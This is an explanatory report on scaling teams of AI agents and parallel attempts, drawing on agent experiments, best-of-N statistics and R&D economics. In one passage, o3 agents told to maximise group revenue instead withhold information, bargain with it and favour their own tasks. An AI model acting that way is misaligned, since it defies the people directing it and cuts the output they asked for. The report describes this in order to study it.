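These figures probably overstate how well the teams that organised themselves did. When a run hit the limit on the number of rounds, the researchers discarded it and tried again, up to twice. They did this 91 times, only for these teams. In both experiments, they also accepted the agents' reports that a function was complete without checking that it passed its tests.

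But the functions were tiny, and one just adds two numbers, which puts any team at a disadvantage. The agents did very little work for each message they exchanged. Agents with larger pieces might lose a smaller share of their time to communication.

### Success on a fixed budget

A team can also be useful if it solves problems that a single agent can't. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared agents' success rates, not their speed. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team. This gave 260 combinations rather than 270, because one model was no longer available for two of the sets. Every arrangement had the same computing budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so the members of a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

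| Arrangement | How it works | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Works alone | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent team | Members work separately, and nobody compares their answers | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised team | Members debate with each other | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised team | A coordinator divides the task and checks the answers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
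| Hybrid team | A coordinator, plus some direct exchanges between members | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Teams whose members communicated took about four to six times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as a lone agent and succeeded about as often. Kim and colleagues also report that these teams had a fifth to a third as many successes per token. Both results can hold under equal budgets only if the budgets exclude some of the tokens that agents spent on messages.

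The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. The next table shows the range across the four kinds of team for five of the six sets. The changes are relative to one agent's success rate, so +80.8 percent on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
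| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks did not divide into separate parts like this. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the building to a third, although only the third was needed. The messages between them used tokens that a single agent could have spent on planning.

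Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 percent of the tasks. This figure comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236x

where x is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when x is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent. The idea is plausible, because an agent that usually succeeds leaves a team less to improve, while coordination still uses up part of the budget. The rule also gave the right answer for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in a check on software repair and command-line tasks.

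The exact threshold is much less certain than the general idea. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well below or well above 45 percent. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. Success is still significantly higher on tasks that single agents do well on, but this doesn't show that extra agents stop helping. The office tasks also don't fit the rule, since the best kind of team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63 percent of the time.

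The full statistical model explains about 37 percent of the variation in success among combinations held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A simpler version, with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 percent, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost no explanatory power. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-back combinations, but these came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest of the data. Predicting success rates on a new set was much harder.

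Kim and colleagues also describe a "hard resource ceiling" at three or four agents, which results largely from the fixed token budget. They estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 turns for ten agents. A budget of 4,800 tokens would then allow about 30 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence. A developer who gave every agent a full budget would avoid this limit but pay more. Even on a fixed budget, the ceiling may be higher, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents in a smaller test of up to nine.

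### Ten agents or twenty

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), the amount of work grows with the team. Each agent in a simulated company always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold at the start. Agents can ask for information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they like, and there is no penalty for sharing. The table gives the average number of tasks a team completed in 20 rounds. The last row is for a simple program that always asks, shares and submits as soon as it can.

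| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 1.5 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 2.3 |
| Simple program | 204.0 | 400.2 | 2.0 |

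For most models, doubling the team raised total output but lowered output per agent. The two models that more than doubled their output started from very low levels. DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing, although its results varied a lot between runs. Because the number of tasks doubled along with the team, the experiment measures throughput and doesn't show whether twenty agents would finish a fixed set of tasks sooner than ten.

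When a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents grew from 10 to 20, its "pipeline efficiency" fell from about 80 to 73 percent, if it is measured the same way for both teams. Yadav and colleagues report a steeper decline, from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, because their two figures measure different things. The 99.8 percent is the share of tasks an agent submitted out of those it had all the information for. The 73.2 percent, like every other figure they give for 20 agents, equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400. Dividing the 10-agent team's completed tasks by 200 in the same way gives 80.5 percent.

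The experiment also shows that copies of one model may fail to help each other. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue, yet ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent as many tasks as the simple program. The figure rose to 95 percent when a program answered all requests for information, so the agents could do the tasks when they received the information. About 39 percent of o3's private notes mentioned withholding information, bargaining with it or putting the agent's own tasks first.

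Some models may therefore show something like the reduced effort that psychologists found in human groups. It isn't universal, since the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such reasoning. It may also be fairly easy to counter, since a small bonus for each piece of information shared almost tripled the o3 team's output.

### Tokens per agent and tokens in total

Wu and colleagues counted the tokens that teams of 1 to 32 agents used to build web software, such as an online shop or a system for managing a library. Tokens per agent fell at first, were lowest with six to eight agents in all eight projects, and then rose. Total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest. The researchers did not measure how long the teams took or how good their software was.

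A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a project needs F tokens of planning whatever the team size, w tokens for each agent's own work, and m tokens for each agent to keep up with each member of the team. With p agents, the total is F + wp + mp², which rises with every agent. The average per agent is

F/p + w + mp

which is lowest when p = √(F/m), for the same reason that a single collector's best team was a square root. If F is 64 times m, the average is lowest with eight agents, even though eight agents cost more than one.

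Wu and colleagues also tried a team with a coordinator and specialists, similar to the surgical team that Brooks favoured. On five web projects, the team completed 85.7 percent of the required features, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used about the same number of tokens. The team took 34 percent longer on average, or 6 percent longer when one project was excluded.

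### Teams of up to a thousand

Developers have reported much larger jobs than these. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. The agents worked on the same code without active human help, and their compiler can compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. This is good evidence that a team of agents can complete a large, connected piece of software, but it doesn't show how much sooner 16 agents finish than one.

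*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares an old and a new way of organising large teams of AI agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Each team had to rebuild SQLite, a database program, using only its documentation. In the new system, planning agents divide the job into smaller and smaller parts, and worker agents, usually running on cheaper models, carry them out. Both teams used the model Grok 4.5 and had the same time budget. The new team passed 80 percent of a hidden set of tests in four hours, while the old one ran into so much trouble that Cursor had to pause it within two hours. Since the model and time budget were the same, the improvement came from better organisation.

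One obstacle was Git, the program that most developers use to record and combine changes to code. It makes some users wait while it handles others, which is a problem when hundreds of agents use it. An earlier Cursor team, which built a web browser, peaked at about 1,000 recorded changes an hour. Cursor then wrote its own replacement for Git, and its teams now peak at about 1,000 changes a second. More changes don't necessarily mean faster progress. Two planners who don't know about each other may design the same feature differently, and somebody then has to reconcile the designs.

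Lin suspects these teams benefit less from working in parallel than from giving each agent less to remember. A planner never sees the details of the code, and a worker sees only one narrow part. If that is right, a single agent might achieve much of the same quality by doing the parts in turn and starting each with a fresh memory. Comparing a team with an agent that tries to remember everything would then exaggerate the benefit of working in parallel. Grossman gave a similar warning about comparing a team with a lone worker who uses a poor method.

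*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), from Anthropic, describes the largest of these teams, in which 1,000 agents wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, and they finished in 28.7 hours. In September 2026, dozens of agents working with a researcher had needed 11 days, about nine times as long.

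Most of this improvement may not have come from adding agents. The second team used a newer model, started with 47 results that the first team had already proved, and wrote a much shorter proof, with one third as many output tokens. Because it took a ninth of the time, its 1,000 agents produced text only about three times as fast as the first team's few dozen. The average agent therefore produced much less text per hour, perhaps because agents spent much of their time waiting for each other or for the computer to check proofs, or because the newer model generated text more slowly.

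The developers hit hardware limits first. When all the agents shared one machine, it could handle only about 100, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this, but the agents then needed another way to share their work. They used a database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished, so the lead didn't have to pass on every message. Such records matter, because early attempts at the September proof failed when agents lost track of the project's state.

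### Checking and merging the results

Formal proofs are unusually easy to combine. Once a computer has checked a result, other agents can rely on it after reading only the statement, however long its proof is. Few other kinds of work have such a short and reliable summary. For example, two pieces of ordinary software can each pass their own tests and still not work together.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many turns checking adds in other work. Independent teams, whose answers nobody compared, succeeded 37.0 percent of the time and took 11.4 turns. Centralised teams succeeded 46.3 percent of the time but took 27.7 turns. Some of the extra turns went on dividing the task, so checking accounts for only part of the difference.

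If one person has to review everything the agents produce, that person's reviewing speed limits the speedup. When reviewing a piece of code takes one twentieth of the time an agent needs to write it, adding agents can make the work at most about 20 times faster. Automatic tests can raise this limit by leaving the reviewer less to read. Several reviewers could work at once, but they would also have to make sure that the parts they approve fit together.

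Safety checks don't have to create the same kind of queue, because many can run at the same time if there is enough computing power. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent run, an automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and another system reviewed the agents' actions later. Checking an action before it takes effect still delays the agent that takes it.

### Whether better models make better teams

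The controlled experiments all used models older than the current ones, and newer models could change the results in either direction. A better model makes a single agent harder for a team to outperform. If Kim and colleagues are right about the threshold, then as single agents get better, teams will improve success rates on fewer and fewer tasks, although teams could still finish sooner.

Better models may also coordinate better. Anthropic's September team needed a special platform to keep track of the proof and a researcher to direct the work, while the November team needed only a general-purpose database and no direction. But the November team also inherited 47 results, so it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to the model. Greater ability doesn't guarantee cooperation. Yadav and colleagues tested eight models and found that more capable ones didn't reliably complete more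 tasks, and o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini.

Even if agents coordinated perfectly, steps that must wait for earlier ones would still limit how much adding agents could speed up a task. A faster model would finish those steps sooner, but it would also speed up an agent working alone.

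## Many workers attempting the same problem

Workers can each attempt a whole job instead of dividing it, and whoever needs the answer can keep the best result. Computer scientists call this *best-of-N*, where N is the number of attempts. The attempts need no coordination, so an extra one never delays the others. But most attempts contribute nothing to the final result, and the value of adding more depends on how likely each is to succeed and how much the attempts differ from one another.

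### When one success is enough

Suppose each attempt to prove a theorem succeeds with probability q, whatever happens to the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^N

The table uses q = 1 percent. The last two columns assume that each attempt takes one week and that the team keeps trying until somebody succeeds.

| Attempts at once, N | Chance of at least one success | Percentage points added by one more attempt | Expected weeks until a success | Speedup |
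|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.90 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 | 1.6 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.00004 | 1.0 | 100 |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, adding one to N existing attempts raises the chance of at least one success by q(1 − q)^N, because the extra attempt matters only if all the others fail. While the overall chance of success is low, the others nearly always fail, so ten times as many attempts give almost ten times the chance. Once success is likely, the extra attempt is rarely needed.

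If a week-long attempt succeeds with probability q, the speedup can't exceed 1/q, because even a huge team needs a week for one attempt. Harder problems have a smaller q, so they can benefit from more workers. If q is one in a million, 1,000 attempts are still almost exactly 1,000 times as likely to produce a success as one attempt.

Some problems need several ideas. The essay *Adding cooks to the broth* supposes that a project needs k ideas, which occur to its researchers at random moments. If m is the number of ideas the whole team can expect in the time available, the chance of having at least k of them is

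1 − e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

With k = 1 this is 1 − e^(−m), and the returns follow the same pattern as in the table. With larger k, the returns increase at first. Suppose a project needs ten ideas in ten years, and each researcher averages 0.09 ideas a year. One researcher has about one chance in 24 million of succeeding, and two have about one in 52,000. Ten researchers have a 41 percent chance, and twenty have a 98 percent chance.

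The increase comes from pooling ideas. If the ten researchers worked in isolation, one of them would have to think of everything, and the chance that any of them would succeed would be about one in 2.4 million. The essay leaves out the cost of running a large team, and its basic model lets ideas come in any order.

### When results are graded

Often an attempt gets a score instead of simply succeeding or failing. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N should be near the level that one attempt in N exceeds. The share of attempts more than u standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−u²/2)/(u√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives

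u²/2 + ln u + ½ ln(2π) = ln N

For large N, the first term is much the largest on the left, so u is about √(2 ln N). The expected best score is therefore about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Wang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) that this approximation overestimates the best score at practical sizes, because the terms it leaves out still matter. The next table assumes an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

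| Attempts, N | Expected best score | Approximate formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 87.2 |

The first tenfold increase adds 15 points, the second about 10 and the third about 7.

Extra attempts are worth more when a few results are far better than the rest. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) simulated research projects with such payoffs. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the largest in each set of 100 averaged about $335,000, or 48 times as much. In the table, the best of 100 is only one and a half times the average.

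### Copies that make the same mistakes

Even workers who choose their projects independently will sometimes duplicate each other's work. In Scherer's simulation, each project landed at random on one of 100 possible payoffs. When there were 100 projects, about 36 landed on a payoff that another had already taken, and earned nothing. Scherer notes that duplication would be worse if an organisation favoured certain approaches. The same waste can occur across a field when rival laboratories make the same discovery.

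Copies of an AI model are likely to favour the same approaches because they had the same training. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the others, so that it solves 1 percent of the set on the first attempt. Ten attempts at each problem would solve 9.1 percent, which is hard to tell from the 9.6 percent in the first table. A hundred attempts would solve 43 percent instead of 63, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

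For graded results, let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' scores. You can write each copy's score as

μ + σ(√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Z)

where C is luck that all the copies share and Z is each copy's own. Both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best copy selects a high Z but can't change C, so the expected best score is about

μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × √(2 ln N)

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the copies keep 71 percent of the gain from repeated attempts, and if ρ is 0.9, they keep 32 percent. In the example with an average of 50, the best of 100 copies scores 67.7 when ρ is 0.5 and 57.9 when ρ is 0.9, compared with 75.1 for independent attempts. A hundred copies with a correlation of 0.5 do about as well as 16 independent attempts.

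*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a much stricter limit, counting N attempts with correlation ρ as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. This is never more than 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, a hundred attempts count as about nine and no number counts as more than ten. The formula is right for someone who averages the attempts, because shared errors don't cancel out. But for someone who can recognise the best attempt, the same hundred are worth about 70 independent ones.

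### Starting several projects and dropping the losers

A manager can fund several attempts through the early, cheap stages and then continue with the most promising. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, analysed this strategy for the US Air Force at RAND, a research institute. The case for it was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which design would be best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

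Scherer recounts an example from an article that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 40 percent, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. With N prototypes, the chance that all are poor is 0.6^N, so

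expected cost in millions of dollars = 10N + 50 + 50 × 0.6^N

expected months = 40 + 30 × 0.6^N

| Prototypes | Expected cost, $ million | Expected months | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to 3, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

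A second prototype makes the project faster and cheaper. It costs $10 million but lowers the chance of ending up with a poor design from 60 to 36 percent, which saves $12 million on average. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared only projects that start together. He added the last row of the table, in which a manager builds another prototype only if the previous one was poor. This plan is the cheapest but also the slowest, and it is the best in the table if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Working in sequence has a further advantage if people can learn from each failure.

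Combining parallel and sequential trials often works well. Scherer considered research in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the trials have to run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of at least one success. If a second round is possible, the best plan is to run 87 trials in the first year and another 87 only if those all fail. This plan takes about 123 trials on average and has an 83 percent chance of success. Third and fourth rounds add little profit.

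The American atomic bomb project initially backed five ways of producing fissionable material and carried four into production. Scherer notes that the methods' ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing one early would have been risky.

### A hundred agents in teams of ten

When workers attempt a problem separately and only the best result is kept, the other workers' discoveries go unused. Teammates can share discoveries, but a team of any size produces only one result. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues split a fixed number of AI agents into several teams and kept the best team's result.

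They used 12 tasks that a computer could score, such as writing fast programs for AI chips, completing formal proofs and locating a source of groundwater pollution. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours on each task, except for one task on which they worked for six. Unlike most of the teams in the previous section, these teams had no assigned division of labour. Every member attempted the whole task and could read and post notes on a team forum.

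The table compares ten teams of ten with 100 separate agents. The last column gives the difference that a statistical model predicted from the average and spread of the scores.

| Task | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams | Measured difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 | +188% | +223% |
| Chip program: attention layer | 11.83 | 16.54 | +40% | +1% |
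| Chip program: vision network | 6.29 | 8.33 | +33% | +13% |
| Groundwater pollution | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22% | +11% |
| Classifying nodes in a network | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17% | +13% |
| Attacking a web browser | 6.0 | 7.0 | +17% | +21% |
| Balancing load across chips | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9% | +6% |
| Interpreting gravity data | 33.1 | 34.6 | +5% | −1% |
| Designing a stiff beam | 11.50 | 11.70 | +2% | −18% |
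| Placing advertisements | 77.3 | 77.8 | +1% | −28% |
| Choosing data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 | −2% | −16% |
| Chip program: text generation | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% | −7% |

The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average advantage across all 12 was 27 percent. Without the formal proofs, the average falls to 12 percent. The researchers ran only ten or eleven teams on each task, so the figures for the best of ten depend heavily on one team. The comparison of five teams with 50 agents is slightly more reliable, and the teams won on 11 tasks in that comparison.

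Wang and colleagues also ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8 to 30 percent. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Teams of 100 also scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks.

Each of these very large teams was run only once or twice per task. Their forum also listed only the newest and unread posts, while smaller teams could see the whole list, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline. Ten was also not always the best size. On the network task, two teams of 50 both got the maximum score of 100.

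Agents copying each other may be one reason for the decline. When one agent in a team of nine submitted a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good solution quickly, but it leaves fewer agents looking for a different one.

### Average and spread

Wang and colleagues explain their results with the formula for the best of several normal scores. On the network task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of 100 normal scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. The predictions are therefore

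100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7

10 teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1. Making a tenth as many attempts lowers the best score by about one standard deviation, but teamwork raised the average by more than two standard deviations. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from variation between attempts.

The model predicted the winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. When it was wrong, it had usually overestimated the 100 separate agents. On the advertising task, some runs failed badly, which lowered the average to 62.0 and raised the standard deviation to 17.9. Failed runs widen the spread without making an excellent run more likely, so the formula predicted a best score of 107 on a scale that ends at 100, when the actual best was 77.

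On the attention-layer program, the agents' scores clustered just below 12, and the formula again predicted a best score well above their actual best. Eight of the ten teams beat all 100 separate agents, so on this task sharing discoveries led to higher scores than making many more separate attempts.

Teams again helped less when the individual agents were stronger. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model tested on eight of the tasks, teams did better than separate agents on three tasks, about as well on three, and slightly worse on the formal proofs. On the browser task, separate agents led until both groups reached the maximum score.

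### Building on earlier results

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system whose workers improve one another's solutions. The tasks were 30 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and each worker was an AI agent with its own GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models. Whenever a worker became free, a program gave it an earlier solution to improve, or sometimes two to combine, so no worker had to wait for the others. The scores are percentile ranks, so 60 means that the system beat 60 percent of the other entries on average.

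| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, each attempt from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four workers needed three hours to reach the score that one worker reached in 24. That is a speedup of about 8, or an efficiency of 2, although standard errors of nearly four points make the exact figure uncertain. An efficiency above 1 suggests the lone worker wasn't using the best method for working alone. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single worker is more likely to get stuck improving a mediocre solution.

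Going from four workers to eight made no clear difference after 24 or 72 hours. Replacing the model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, with its successor helped far more, raising the 24-hour score of eight workers from 71.8 to 81.5.

In the last row, workers couldn't see earlier solutions. They started quickly but levelled off at about the same score as one worker who could see them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel workers need to share results. But these workers also forgot their own solutions after each submission, so the test didn't isolate the effect of sharing. Eight isolated workers who could each keep improving their own solutions might have done better.

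The researchers fitted a formula to the scores for one, two, four and eight workers. With p workers and t hours,

score = 100 × g/(g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854p + 1)

The logarithms must be base 10 to match the scores. For one worker and 24 hours, g is 1.35 and the predicted score is 57.4, close to the measured 56.8. The formula accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the scores, but it fits less well where the extra workers stopped helping. At 24 hours, it predicts that the score rises from 69.7 with four workers to 73.8 with eight, but the measured score rose only from 71.2 to 71.8. It also can't describe a team so large that adding workers lowers the score, because its predictions always rise with p.

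The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours, C, between workers and time. The product of p and t is then fixed, and the two logarithms have the largest product when they are equal. This happens when 4.854p = 2.631t, so

p = √(2.631C/4.854)

With 192 GPU-hours, the best choice is about ten workers for 19 hours. With four times as many GPU-hours, the best choice is about 20 workers for 38 hours. Both are extrapolations, because the experiment used at most eight workers.

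### Choosing the wrong winner

Keeping the best attempt requires a way to recognise it. Automatic scoring avoids a queue for a human reviewer, but a high score can be partly luck. If the errors in the scores vary as much as the true quality of the attempts, choosing the top-scoring attempt brings only 71 percent of the improvement that perfect scoring would.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that eight workers did much worse when agents scored their own work. They reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, compared with 71.8 and 76.0 when a separate program did the scoring on hidden data. In one case, a bug gave an agent's solution a perfect score whatever it predicted. More attempts make it more likely that one of them has a fault like this and is chosen as the best.

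### Keeping the best solution and forgetting the rest

Agents can also remember too much. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four separate agents, and a team of four that could see each other's solutions. Three times during each run, the team's members discarded their notes and every solution except the best, and restarted from that one. Each setup had the same amount of money to spend, so each agent in a group of four had about a quarter of what the lone agent had. The table gives averages over three runs.

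| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Program for a simulated chip, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, points | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model, error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents beat a single agent on three of the four tasks, even though each had less money. The team did best on all four tasks. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing solutions from the effect of forgetting, but a second experiment partly does.

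Tan and colleagues took runs of the programming contest that had nearly stalled, and either continued them or made the agents forget. Continuing improved the best score by 1.6 percent for one agent, 1.9 percent for four separate agents and 1.4 percent for the team. Forgetting improved it more in all three arrangements, by 4.5, 7.0 and 9.2 percent respectively, and cost a little over half as much because the agents had less text to reread. The team's results varied a lot, so its lead over the separate agents is uncertain.

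Agents with long histories made smaller changes and eventually made almost no new attempts. On the simulated chip, lone agents produced no new program in 532 of their 763 turns. One wrote that it had reached a practical limit when its program took 1,710 clock cycles. It later reduced this to 1,644, and a team with forgetting reached 1,077. A lone agent that has stopped improving may therefore benefit more from starting fresh than from working with other agents.

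## How economists measure the return to more researchers

The experiments with AI agents lasted hours or days, and each team worked on one task at a time. On a much larger scale, economists have studied how much faster a field or a whole economy advances when more people do research. They can't rerun history with a different number of researchers, so they fit formulas to past records of research and technological progress.

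### The idea production function

The usual formula goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Economists call it the idea production function:

dA/dt = δA^(1−β)R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, which might be the number of transistors on a chip, or the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. R is research input, usually the number of researchers or a measure of research spending. The constant δ converts research input into progress, and its value depends on the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

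(dA/dt)/A = δR^λ/A^β

The research exponent, λ, measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many. Economists call the loss from working in parallel the "stepping on toes" effect. It can occur when several firms race for the same patent and repeat much of each other's work.

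The other exponent, β, describes how much harder discoveries become as technology advances. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once technology has doubled, and if β is 2, they achieve a quarter. If one researcher works for ten years instead of ten researchers working for one, nobody can duplicate a colleague's work, so the loss from λ disappears, but the later discoveries are still just as hard.

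Some earlier growth models set λ to 1 and β to 0, which makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. Jones argued that this prediction doesn't fit the record of industrialised economies. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues reported falling research productivity across many industries and products. For example, the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper of the same title estimates that total American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, although productivity has not grown any faster.

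### Crowding or harder problems

A field that needs more and more researchers to keep up its pace could have a low λ, a high β or both. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate g_R and technology at a steady rate g_A. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if R^λ and A^β rise equally fast, so

λg_R = βg_A, or λ/β = g_A/g_R

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied this to Bloom and colleagues' data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). From 1948 to 2014, American research input grew by 5.15 percent a year and productivity by 1.41 percent, so λ/β is about 0.27. Many pairs of λ and β have that ratio. The table shows what three of them imply if research input suddenly rises to ten times what it would otherwise have been and stays at that multiple.

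| λ | β | Pace of progress just after the increase | Eventual level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 10 times as fast | 1.9 times as high |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 3.2 times as fast | 1.9 times as high |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.8 times as fast | 1.9 times as high |

The immediate effect of increasing research input depends only on λ, but multiplying that input by k eventually multiplies A by k^(λ/β), so the eventual effect depends only on the ratio λ/β. The ratio may be enough to forecast how far technology will get in the long run, but forecasting how much sooner a sudden increase in research would bring results requires λ itself.

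All three pairs fit a history of steady growth equally well. Real growth isn't perfectly steady, but American research input and productivity have risen together, with a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues suggest that when two series have a correlation ρ, n observations are only as useful for separating their effects as n(1 − ρ²) independent ones. The 67 years of American data are therefore equivalent to about three independent observations.

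Economists could more easily separate λ from the effect of problems getting harder if research input sometimes jumped or fell while technology stayed about the same. Any change in the pace of progress would then reflect λ, because the problems would be no harder than before.

### What the data say about λ

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. They wrote that there was no consensus on its value, and that some economists had considered values above 1 because researchers can benefit from having more colleagues. A lower value wouldn't have changed their main conclusion. With λ at 0.75, the productivity of American research still falls by 4.1 percent a year, compared with 5.3 percent when λ is 1.

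They also had reason to expect less crowding in their data than in a simple count of researchers, because they measured research input as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. If a growing field has to hire less able people at lower pay, this measure rises by less than the number of staff. A study that counts heads would attribute the weaker recruits' lower output to a low λ. Copies of an AI model would all be equally able, so this cause of diminishing returns wouldn't apply to them, although they might duplicate each other's ideas more often.

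Other economists have estimated much lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates between 0.10 and 0.56 from older studies. Several come from equations that relate research to patents. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many estimates and found an average of about 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. Studies that measured research input by labour tended to find higher values, perhaps because part of any increase in spending goes on higher pay.

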